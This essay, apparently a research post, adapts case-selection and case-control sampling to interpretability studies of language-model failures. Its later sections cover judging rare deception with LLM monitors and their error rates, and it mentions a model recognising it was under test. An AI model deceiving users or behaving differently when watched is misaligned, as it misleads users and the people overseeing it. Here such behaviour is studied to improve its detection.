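Interpretability researchers can usually make the equivalent observation. If they suspect that an attention head makes the model refuse, they can ablate the head on each request and measure how far the refusal score falls. They can then choose requests on which the head's effect is typical, rather than requests whose total score is typical. The measurement can still mislead where other components compensate for the ablation, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small.

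### Successes that could have been failures

A study of failures also needs successes for comparison, but many successes are useless for this. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to include a negative case, one where the outcome did not occur, only if the outcome was possible. Someone studying the causes of war would learn little from the peace between Bolivia and Mongolia, because the two countries could hardly have fought each other.

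Researchers can learn little about deception from an honest answer to a request for a pancake recipe, because the model had no reason to deceive anyone. Peace between Bolivia and Mongolia is similarly uninformative about the causes of war. An honest answer would be more informative if a customer asked about a product's faults and the model had been told to sell as many as possible. The model would also have to know about the faults, since otherwise a false answer would be a mistake rather than deception.

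Irrelevant successes can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a deception detector flags 90 of 100 deceptive answers. It also flags 40 of 100 honest answers that the model gave when it had a reason to deceive, and none of 10,000 honest answers about recipes. Over all the honest answers, its false alarm rate is

40 / 10,100 = 0.4 per cent.

However, the rate was 40 per cent where deception was possible, so the detector may be responding largely to the temptation and only partly to the deception. If the mix of conversations was realistic, a developer could still use the 0.4 per cent figure to estimate how many ordinary conversations the detector would flag.

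It is better to judge whether failure is possible by the situation in the prompt than by whether the model has actually failed on it. Counting only prompts where the model has failed would exclude those that give it a strong reason to deceive but on which it is always honest, and these may be the most informative successes. However, the model may not take the situation seriously, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

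Researchers with a mistaken view of what is possible will also exclude the wrong cases. Before Betley and colleagues' experiments, a researcher studying the effects of insecure code would probably have ignored the model's answers to questions unrelated to code. Those answers turned out to contain the most surprising failures. Testing a small random sample of the excluded prompts would help guard against this mistake and take little effort.

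The principle is largely compatible with Seawright's argument that every case in a carefully defined population can help to test whether a cause is necessary, if the researcher limits the population to cases where the outcome is possible. An honest answer about pancakes then falls outside the population, and every case inside it can help with the test.

### What simulations show about the rules

Random selection avoids the researcher's own biases, but it needs a reasonably large sample. Seawright and Gerring simulated this with a variable that runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. They drew 500 random samples of five cases and 500 of 1,000. The sample averages centred on 0.508 and 0.499, so neither size was biased. But the averages of the small samples had a standard deviation of 0.128, against 0.009 for the large ones. This follows from the usual formula,

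standard deviation of the sample average = standard deviation of the variable / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of cases in the sample.

A small random sample also tends to miss anything rare. If a model fails on 10 per cent of prompts, five random prompts will contain no failure 59 per cent of the time. Sampling only from the failures solves this, but if a fifth of the failures have a particular cause, a random sample of five will still miss that cause 33 per cent of the time.

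Interpretability researchers can use large samples when a program runs the analysis, because it can ablate an attention head on 1,000 prompts as easily as on five. They still need rules for choosing small samples when a person has to interpret each case, as with many attribution graphs.

Herron and Quinn (2016) compared nine case selection methods by simulation in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*. Random, influential and diverse selection generally did best at estimating causal effects. When a researcher could study only one or two cases, the very simple method of choosing from the largest cell of a two-by-two table of cause and outcome was competitive.

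As Humphreys and Jacobs describe the set-up, the researcher selected between one and 20 of 10,000 cases, and studying a case closely revealed exactly how its outcome depended on the cause. That assumption is optimistic for a country, but an ablation reveals something close to this about a prompt, so the results may apply better to language models than to politics.

The advice about the largest cell would often lead an interpretability researcher to study a success. In the invented model A, for example, the largest cell contains the 855 correct answers with the attention head active. Studying that cell makes sense for estimating the head's average effect, because it contains most of the prompts that contribute to the average, but it contains no errors and so is the wrong cell for explaining them.

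Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested 11 rules for choosing just two cases. In their simulations, the outcome *y* depends on a cause *x*, one other factor and random noise. The researcher estimates the effect of the cause from cases *i* and *j* as

(*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*) / (*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*).

The true effect is 1. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures how far the estimates typically are from the true effect and gives large errors extra weight. Both columns come from 1,000 simulated samples of 100 cases with the same settings.

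| Rule for choosing the pair | Error | Error in another set of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 17.35 | 7.30 |
| Outcomes differ most | 12.79 | 7.15 |
| Other factor differs least | 6.93 | 5.65 |
| Cause differs most | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Cause differs most and other factor least | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same, but outcomes also differ most | 1.56 | 1.52 |

The exact figures for random pairs mean little, because when two cases have almost the same value of the cause, the formula divides by nearly zero and the estimate can be enormous. With the normally distributed variables used here, the expected squared error of a random pair is infinite, so a few pairs with huge errors determine each simulated figure. The ranking of the rules is more reliable, because the good rules gave nearly identical results both times.

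An ablation is an ideal version of the rule with the lowest error in the table. The researcher compares two runs of the same prompt, in which the component's activity differs and everything outside the model's computation stays the same. This provides a matched pair, but the researcher still has to choose the prompts. The simulations by Plümper and colleagues give little help with that choice because they assume that the cause has the same effect in every case. An attention head's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so a researcher who wants its average effect needs many prompts or a representative selection.

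This also helps explain why Herron and Quinn found random selection so much more useful. Plümper and colleagues point out that this result concerned samples of at least five or seven cases, and agree that random selection can work once there are enough cases. The number needed depends on how much the cases vary and how strong the effect is.

Choosing a pair because the outcomes differ made the best simple rule about four times worse. This result may not count against patching between a success and a failure, because Plümper and colleagues limit their advice to researchers who already have a cause in mind and want to measure its effect. Someone who compares a success with a failure is often still looking for the cause. The same pair would give a poor estimate of how much the cause matters in general, so a researcher should measure that on new prompts chosen without looking at the model's answers.

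The error of the better rules roughly doubled when the outcome was yes or no. This is a reason for studies of language models to record the gap between the scores of two names, or the strength of a refusal, as well as whether the response was right.

Humphreys and Jacobs doubt that any selection rule is best in general. In one of their examples, a cause can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, and never negatively. The researcher knows the cause and outcome in six cases and can check the intermediate step in two. The aim is to reduce uncertainty about the average effect. The expected variance that remained was

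- 0.0151 after checking one case with both the cause and the outcome, and one with neither
- 0.0156 after checking two cases with both
- 0.0173 after checking two cases that went against the overall pattern.

Two successes were therefore almost as informative as the best choice. But this depends on the assumptions, and Humphreys and Jacobs give another example in which a case with both the cause and the outcome would add no information. They recommend listing what each choice of cases might reveal, how likely each finding is and how much uncertainty would remain. For a failure with an unknown mechanism, a researcher may not know enough to estimate the likelihoods or the remaining uncertainty, but can at least ask whether any finding would change the conclusion.

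### When it is right to study only successes

In *Selecting appropriate cases when tracing causal mechanisms*, Beach and Pedersen (2018) disagree with much of this advice. They think of a mechanism as a system of interacting parts that passes an effect from cause to outcome. They argue that researchers who want to learn how such a system works should study only typical cases, in which the cause, the outcome and the conditions that the mechanism needs are all present. A case without the outcome may not contain a working mechanism to trace.

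This is a good defence of studies such as Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect object task. They wanted to find out how GPT-2 small names the right person, so it made sense to study prompts on which it does. Including errors at that stage could have mixed several mechanisms together. The defence does not justify claiming that the same account explains the errors.

A correct answer is not always a typical case in Beach and Pedersen's sense, because the model may have guessed. Beach and Pedersen also assume that the mechanism works the same way in all the cases the researcher wants to generalise to. That is doubtful for language models, since GPT-2 small can use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. A researcher would have to check that a circuit runs on each kind of prompt before generalising across them.

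Beach and Pedersen suggest that once researchers understand a mechanism, they can trace it through a deviant case, where the outcome did not occur, to find where it breaks down. The breakdown may reveal a condition that the original account left out. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they traced many of GPT-2 small's errors back to the object in the sentence. This approach will not explain a deceptive answer if the model's usual mechanisms all worked properly.

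Some studies don't try to generalise. Saylor (2018), in *Why Causal Mechanisms and Process Tracing Should Alter Case Selection Guidance*, argues that explaining the outcome of an individual case is different from testing a pattern across cases, so the usual selection rules fit single-case explanations badly. For example, a developer investigating why a released model deleted a customer's files can't choose which case to study. Selection rules matter again if the developer wants to claim that other models delete files for the same reason.

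### One prompt with two outcomes

Political scientists struggle to find cases similar enough to compare. To study the effect of wealth on democracy, Seawright and Gerring looked for countries with similar backgrounds but different incomes. Their method matched countries only on the origin of their legal system and the latitude of their capital. It paired Costa Rica with Benin, and India with Singapore, matches that Seawright and Gerring describe as superficial. A fuller list of background factors would make close matches even harder to find.

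Language models can provide a much closer match, because each token is usually chosen partly at random. The same prompt can lead to a good response on one run and a bad one on the next. Until the two responses first differ, the model's internal activity is the same in both runs, apart from tiny rounding differences.

When two runs start from the same prompt and only one fails, the prompt cannot explain the difference, as with the pairs of responses that Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared. Researchers can find out which random choice of token mattered by keeping the opening of the bad response, having the model complete it many times, and repeating this with a longer opening. If the model fails in 30 per cent of runs from the prompt alone, 33 per cent after the first sentence of the bad response, and 85 per cent after the second, the second sentence is the place to look. In the reasoning models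 that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the opening sentence could be enough to decide whether the model refused.

Differences in internal activity are harder to interpret later in the responses, because the model is by then processing different words and some of the differences will only reflect that. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the activity soon after the responses diverge.

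To explain why a prompt makes failure likely, researchers need to change the prompt or the model. Karvonen and colleagues changed the prompt by renaming the misleading parameters in the code that Gemma had to explain. The original and edited prompts are a most-similar pair, and with 30 responses to each, the difference in results is unlikely to be luck.

Prompts that produce both outcomes are also a selected group. If a model fails on a prompt with probability *p*, the chance that *n* responses include at least one failure and one success is

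1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If a model misbehaves on a prompt with probability *p*, 30 responses will almost certainly include both correct behaviour and misbehaviour when *p* is 50 per cent. The chance of getting both falls to 26 per cent when *p* is 1 or 99 per cent, and to 3 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent. A study that compares correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt will therefore consist mostly of prompts on which both behaviours are fairly likely.

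### The population of prompts

Seawright and Gerring define most of their types of case by comparison with a population, and warn that researchers who know little about the population cannot use their methods. This matters for research on models because, although a researcher can list the world's 200 or so countries, nobody can list all the prompts that a model might receive.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 prompts right. If a right answer counts as 1 and an error as 0, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so an error lies 3 standard deviations from the average. A researcher then adds 9,000 easy prompts, and the model gets them all right. The average rises to 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1, and the same error now lies almost 10 standard deviations away. The error looks more extreme, although neither the model nor its answer has changed.

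One solution is to define the population by the procedure that generates the prompts, such as a set of templates and a list of names. The resulting population is exact but narrow. Another is to use records of real conversations, as Karvonen and colleagues did for most of their prompts. Real conversations are closer to what developers care about, but they change as people find new uses for a model, and the records may contain few examples of attacks invented later.

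A large number of prompts can also make a study seem to have more evidence than it has. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts, but all of them came from 15 templates. That is a very large sample for a conclusion about those templates, but closer to a sample of 15 for a conclusion about other ways of wording the task. If a head's effect varied between templates as much as the variable in Seawright and Gerring's simulation varied between cases, the average over 15 random templates would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which the researcher could reduce only by adding templates, not by generating more prompts from each.

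## A sampling plan for one failure, worked through

The proposed plan below combines these rules to study a single failure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but figures for most of its steps come from Zhang and colleagues' work on the indirect object task.

1. Define the failure and the population of prompts.
2. Draw prompts from that population without looking at the model's answers.
3. Label each response as a success or a failure.
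4. Keep all the failures and a random sample of the successes, and record how many successes each sampled one represents.
5. Pair failures with similar successes, and pick out deviant cases.
6. Study some of these closely and form a hypothesis about the mechanism.
7. Intervene to repair failures and to cause them in successes.
8. Test the hypothesis on new prompts against a simple baseline.

### Drawing the prompts

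GPT-2 small fails the indirect object task when it scores the giver's name above the recipient's. The population is every sentence a program can build from 15 templates, two name orders and fixed lists of names, places and objects. Labelling a prompt only requires comparing the two names' scores. The model fails on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

Researchers could find failures faster by starting with prompts that have caused trouble before, but this gives a poor picture of how often a model fails. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared this approach with random sampling at OpenAI. They drew real ChatGPT conversations at random, had an unreleased model write the next response, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Where the rate of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted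 a rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons, while prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved gave the right prediction in only 7. However, the random sample predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

Failures and successes also need to come from the same source. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the others in having sought medical care and received the right tests. A researcher who took a chatbot's failures from user complaints and its successes from a benchmark would have the same problem, because a feature that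 seemed to indicate failure might only reflect how people write when they complain.

### Keeping every error and some of the successes

Medical researchers often use a case-control design to study rare diseases. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* describes how they identify people with the disease (the cases) in a defined population, sample people without it (the controls) from the same population, and compare what the two groups had been exposed to. In the indirect object study, the errors are the cases and the correct answers are the controls.

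This method selects on the outcome, but it avoids the main problem with studying successes alone because both outcomes are in the sample. King and Zeng recommend it for studying war. Their data contain 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. A researcher who kept every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs could save up to 99 per cent of the variable cost of collecting new data while losing little precision.

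Zhang and colleagues kept all 884 errors and 10,000 of the 99,116 correct answers. Errors therefore make up 884 / 10,884 = 8.1 per cent of the sample, although the model's real error rate is 0.88 per cent. To correct for this, each case counts once, and each control counts as

controls available / controls sampled = 99,116 / 10,000 = 9.9.

*Estimating risk ratio from any standard epidemiological design by doubling the cases* (Ning, Lam and Reilly, 2022) explains that controls sampled separately within groups need a separate weight for each group. Suppose 2,000 of the correct answers were close calls, and a researcher kept all of them and 8,000 of the other 97,116. Each close call would count once, and each of the 8,000 would count 12.1 times. The average weight across all 10,000 would still be 9.9.

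An invented example shows what the weights change. Suppose the object is "bone" in a quarter of the errors and a twentieth of the sampled correct answers.

| Object | Errors | Sampled correct answers | Unweighted error rate | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bone" | 221 | 500 | 30.7% | 4.3% |
| Anything else | 663 | 9,500 | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| All prompts | 884 | 10,000 | 8.1% | 0.88% |

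Without weights, the model seems to fail on nearly a third of the prompts about bones, when it really fails on about one in 23. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an error with and without "bone", is the same either way:

(221 × 9,500) / (500 × 663) = 6.3.

Weighting multiplies both counts of correct answers by 9.9, so the factor cancels out. The unweighted sample is therefore enough to test whether the object is associated with errors, but estimating how often the model fails requires the weights.

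*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used this correction after deliberately oversampling translations that looked risky. Major errors made up 6.9 per cent of the 3,000 sampled translations, but an estimated 2.9 per cent of the full collection after weighting.

### How many errors and how many controls

With 400 errors, a researcher can estimate a percentage, such as the share that an intervention repairs, to within about 5 percentage points either way (at 95 per cent confidence). At the model's error rate, collecting 400 errors takes about

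400 / 0.00884 = 45,000 prompts.

That is an average, and to be 95 per cent sure of getting 400, the researcher would need about 49,000.

Each extra control per case helps less than the one before. King and Zeng suggest that researchers will seldom want more than two to five times as many controls as cases when collecting controls takes time or money. Epidemiologists commonly set the limit at four, but *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* (Katki, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) shows that this limit assumes a single test at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Researchers who run thousands of tests need a much stricter threshold to avoid being misled by chance, which makes more than four controls per case worthwhile.

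This applies to interpretability, where a researcher might compare errors with correct answers at each of the 3,574 combinations of head and position that Zhang and colleagues considered. Suppose that one control per error gives a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Katki and colleagues' formula then gives these chances:

| Controls per error | One test, threshold 0.05 | 3,574 tests, threshold 0.05 / 3,574 |
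|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 29% | 53% |
| 10 | 33% | 65% |

A 20 per cent chance at the stricter threshold requires a stronger effect or more errors. Zhang and colleagues had about 11 controls per error, which is reasonable for a broad search. Controls also take almost no effort to collect on this task, because a program labels them.

### Which pairs to compare

The sample can reveal associations, but studying an error closely requires pairing it with particular correct answers. In the traced error, Courtney gives Sara a bone and the model answers "Courtney". Suppose the margin was 0.4 (the margins here are invented). A researcher could compare this error with several kinds of correct answer.

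| Correct answer chosen | Margin | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.6 | Margin, template, names and object |
| One with a similar margin | 0.4 | Template, names and object |
| One with the same template and name order | 3.1 | Margin, names and object |
| The same sentence with "snack" | 2.0 | The object, and whatever follows from it |

Comparing an error with any correct answer mostly means comparing a close call with a confident choice. A head that is more active whenever the model is confident would then seem to prevent errors, even if it had no effect on which name the model chose.

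Matching on margin removes that difference and can change the result considerably. When Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-built circuit with resample ablation, it reproduced 91.2 per cent of all correct answers but only 71.3 per cent of those with margins similar to the errors'. Agreement on errors stayed at about 40 per cent. Differences in margin therefore accounted for more than a third of the gap under resampling, but little of the gap under mean ablation. Matching also left out 79 of the 884 errors, which a researcher should examine separately because they may have a different cause.

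Matching on the margin is risky because the model's computation produces it. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* found that matching on a step between a cause and its outcome biases the estimate of the cause's effect. Suppose a head lowers the right name's lead by 3 on certain prompts, leaving some as close calls and turning others into errors. Comparing only prompts with similar margins would hide much of the head's effect. Template and name order don't have this problem because they are fixed before the model begins to compute, so it makes sense to match on them for the main comparison and report results matched on margin as a check.

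The analysis also has to preserve the pairing. *Thrombosis after Travel*, a commentary on a study that used patients' partners as controls, points out that matching alone does not remove confounding. Partners tend to travel together, so a simple comparison of the two groups would underestimate the effect of travel. Similarly, a researcher who has matched on template should compare each error with its matched control, then combine the differences.

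The method for choosing deviant cases needs a small adjustment when failures are rare. A statistical model that uses the template, names and object might give most prompts a 0.5 per cent chance of failure and the riskiest ones 10 per cent. Every error would then be far from its prediction, so it is more useful to study the errors with the lowest predicted risk and the correct answers with the highest.

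About 20 randomly chosen errors should go alongside these, because a much smaller random sample could easily miss a common cause.

### Repairing errors and causing them

Suppose that, after close study, the researcher hypothesises that some objects, such as the bone, send a misleading signal to the S-Inhibition Heads. The researcher can test this on each pair by patching in both directions. If the hypothesis is right, patching the object's information from the "snack" run into the "bone" run should restore the answer "Sara", and the reverse patch should make the model answer "Courtney".

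Zhang and colleagues did the first kind of test and something close to the second. They made the original circuit reproduce errors by giving it altered signals, but on prompts the full model already got wrong. Causing the same error on prompts the model gets right would be stronger evidence that the signal is enough to produce the error.

Each test needs a control, because any large disturbance can change the answer when two answers score almost equally. The researcher could patch in information from a third object that does not usually accompany errors, and see how often that changes the answer.

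The weights matter again when the researcher applies the same repair to all the prompts. If the repair corrects 70 per cent of errors and spoils 1 per cent of correct answers, then in the sample it repairs 619 errors and loses 100 correct answers, which looks like a great improvement. In the full set of 100,000 prompts, it spoils about 991 correct answers, so the model becomes less accurate. This means that the signal also does something useful elsewhere, but it does not disprove the explanation of the errors.

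### Confirming the result on new prompts

A hypothesis drawn from one set of errors will tend to fit that set well. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept separate prompts for choosing between enlarged circuits and divided them so that no pair of names appeared in both groups. They tested their final choice on new prompts that included 225 errors, enough to estimate its error agreement to within about 6 points either way. A stricter test would also hold back whole templates, to see whether the explanation applies to new wordings.

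They also tested the enlarged circuit with resampling ablation, which they had not used to choose it. Error agreement rose from 40.9 per cent for the original circuit to 60.9 per cent for the enlarged one, and correct agreement rose from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent. The improvement therefore did not depend entirely on using averages.

A simple baseline can show that an impressive result means little. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity outside a circuit with values taken from errors, and the circuit reproduced more of the model's mistakes. But adding a constant to the giver's score reproduced at least as many, so the replacement values may have done little more than push every answer towards the wrong name.

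The margin and the words in the prompt are obvious baselines for a probe that predicts errors. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains why comparing the probe with them requires weights. Suppose a probe catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct answers. In the sample, 707 of the 1,207 flagged prompts, or 59 per cent, are errors. Among all 100,000 prompts, only 12 per cent of the flagged prompts would be errors.

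### A misaligned output in one response per thousand

Misaligned outputs are harder to study because a program cannot recognise them by comparing two scores. Researchers usually have another language model judge the transcripts, and the judge makes mistakes.

Suppose that a model deceives its user in 0.1 per cent of conversations, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. In 100,000 transcripts, the expected numbers are:

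| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 8 per cent of the flagged transcripts are deceptive. A researcher who studied them without checking which were deceptive would mostly be studying honest responses that the judge had wrongly flagged. Suppose some feature is active in 80 per cent of deceptive responses and 10 per cent of honest ones. If it is also active in 10 per cent of the honest responses that the judge flags, it will be active in only about 16 per cent of the flagged set, which makes it look less important than it is.

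A judge's errors can also follow a pattern, which the researcher could mistake for a property of the model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined 148 responses that a judge had wrongly flagged. The judge had made the same type of error in 66 per cent of them, though a second set of labels agreed only moderately with the first.

These assumptions about the judge are fairly generous. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The model recognised 87.1 per cent of similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3.2 per cent of the other pairs as similar. A deception judge with those rates would flag 87 deceptive transcripts along with about 3,200 honest ones.

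A judge that works well on common failures can also do badly on rare ones. AEI, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI's deception monitor caught 84 per cent of deceptive responses and that 81 per cent of its flags were correct. If 4.8 per cent of the responses in that test were deceptive, as with OpenAI's o3 model, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of honest responses. With the same error rates but deception in only 0.1 per cent of responses, about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct.

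### Correcting the rate and checking the flags

If the researcher only needs to know how common deception is, there is a standard correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge whether answers are correct. For failures, it becomes

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (share of failures caught − false-flag rate).

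Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is right. But when failures are rare, the result is very sensitive to the judge's false-flag rate. If that rate were 0.9 per cent, the answer would be 0.21 per cent, more than twice as high. If it were 1.1 per cent, the answer would be below zero. To measure a false-flag rate of 1 per cent to within 0.1 points, people would have to check about 38,000 honest transcripts.

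Reading all 1,089 flagged transcripts would take much less work, about 91 hours at five minutes each, and a study of mechanisms needs the resulting labels anyway. Readers should be able to label a transcript "different failure" as well as "deceptive" or "honest". *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a human review of 25 flags that had seemed to be false alarms because the answer avoided the error the researchers were looking for. In 22 of them, the judge had found another real error.

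The 999 false flags are honest responses that look deceptive, so they are also a demanding test for any proposed sign of deception. The researcher should add a random sample of unflagged transcripts, because the false flags do not represent honest responses in general. If that sample has 1,000 transcripts, each one represents about 99 unflagged transcripts, while each flagged transcript represents only itself.

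The 10 deceptive transcripts that the judge missed are harder to deal with. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts has only a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. If one did appear, it would count as 99 failures, more than the judge caught in total, and the estimated rate would be very uncertain. The transcripts the judge missed might well also involve a different kind of deception from those it caught. A second judge with different instructions would be a better way to find more of them.

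The researcher can then continue as before, rerunning each prompt that led to deception, pairing the deceptive responses with honest ones to the same prompt, and testing any hypothesis in both directions. With 90 confirmed failures, it would be sensible to hold back about 30 for the final test. The result would be accurate only to within about 18 percentage points either way.

### When no failure turns up

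Finding no failures does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so zero failures in *n* trials leaves a rate of up to about

3 / *n*

at 95 per cent confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 conversations without a failure.

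The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. If a judge catches a share *s* of failures, the limit becomes 3 / (*s* × *n*). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a customer-service system and reported none in one set of conversations that contained some. With a judge that catches a fifth of individual failures, ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent would take 15,000 conversations without a flag.

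Some real failures are rarer than one in a thousand. OpenAI estimates in *GPT-5.4 Thinking* that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs will comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted 8 failures in 100,000 responses from one fine-tuned model. At that rate, collecting 400 failures would take 5 million responses.

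Researchers can estimate such rates with fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, sampled from a blend of Qwen 3 4B and a less safe version of it that gives harmful responses more often. This method helps estimate how often the original model fails, but the failures it collects come from the blend. Before drawing conclusions about their mechanism, a researcher would have to check that the original model produces them in the same way.

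### What to report

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting separate agreement figures for correct answers and errors, along with the number of prompts in each group, the size of the circuit and the ablation method. For tasks with more than two possible answers, they also suggest reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the prompts the model gets wrong. This distinguishes a circuit that gives the right answer from one that makes a different mistake than the model.

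A study that follows the whole plan should add the details that let readers reconstruct the sample.

| | Indirect object task | Invented deception study |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 15 templates in two name orders | Conversations from a stated product and period |
| Responses drawn | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 884 | 90 confirmed among 1,089 flagged |
| Successes kept | 10,000, with an average weight of 9.9 | 999 false flags with weight 1, and 1,000 unflagged with weight 99 |
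| Labelling | Higher score of two names | Judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%; people check every flag |
| Failures without a match | 79 when matching on margin | Prompts that led to deception every time |

It should also report how many hypotheses the researchers tried before the one they tested on new prompts, and how often the repair made correct answers wrong.

For the indirect object task, the plan takes little more work than a study of successes, and most of the extra work is interpreting the errors. For the rare deception, most of the work is generating 100,000 responses and reading the flagged ones.

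### When successes are enough

Some projects don't need this plan, including those that draw conclusions only about correct answers. For example, an engineer who wants a smaller model that keeps the original's right answers has no reason to preserve its mistakes.

Errors can also be too rare to affect the result much. Repairing every error on the indirect object task would raise accuracy by only 0.88 percentage points, so leaving the errors out hardly changes an estimate of a head's average effect on accuracy. Leaving them out would matter much more on the difficult science questions, where Gemma-2 2B makes far more errors.

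Sometimes there are too few failures to study. Zhang and colleagues left out an addition task because the model made only seven errors on the test set. If a circuit reproduced five of the seven, its true error agreement could be anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent. The researcher would then have to generate more prompts or make no claim about the errors.
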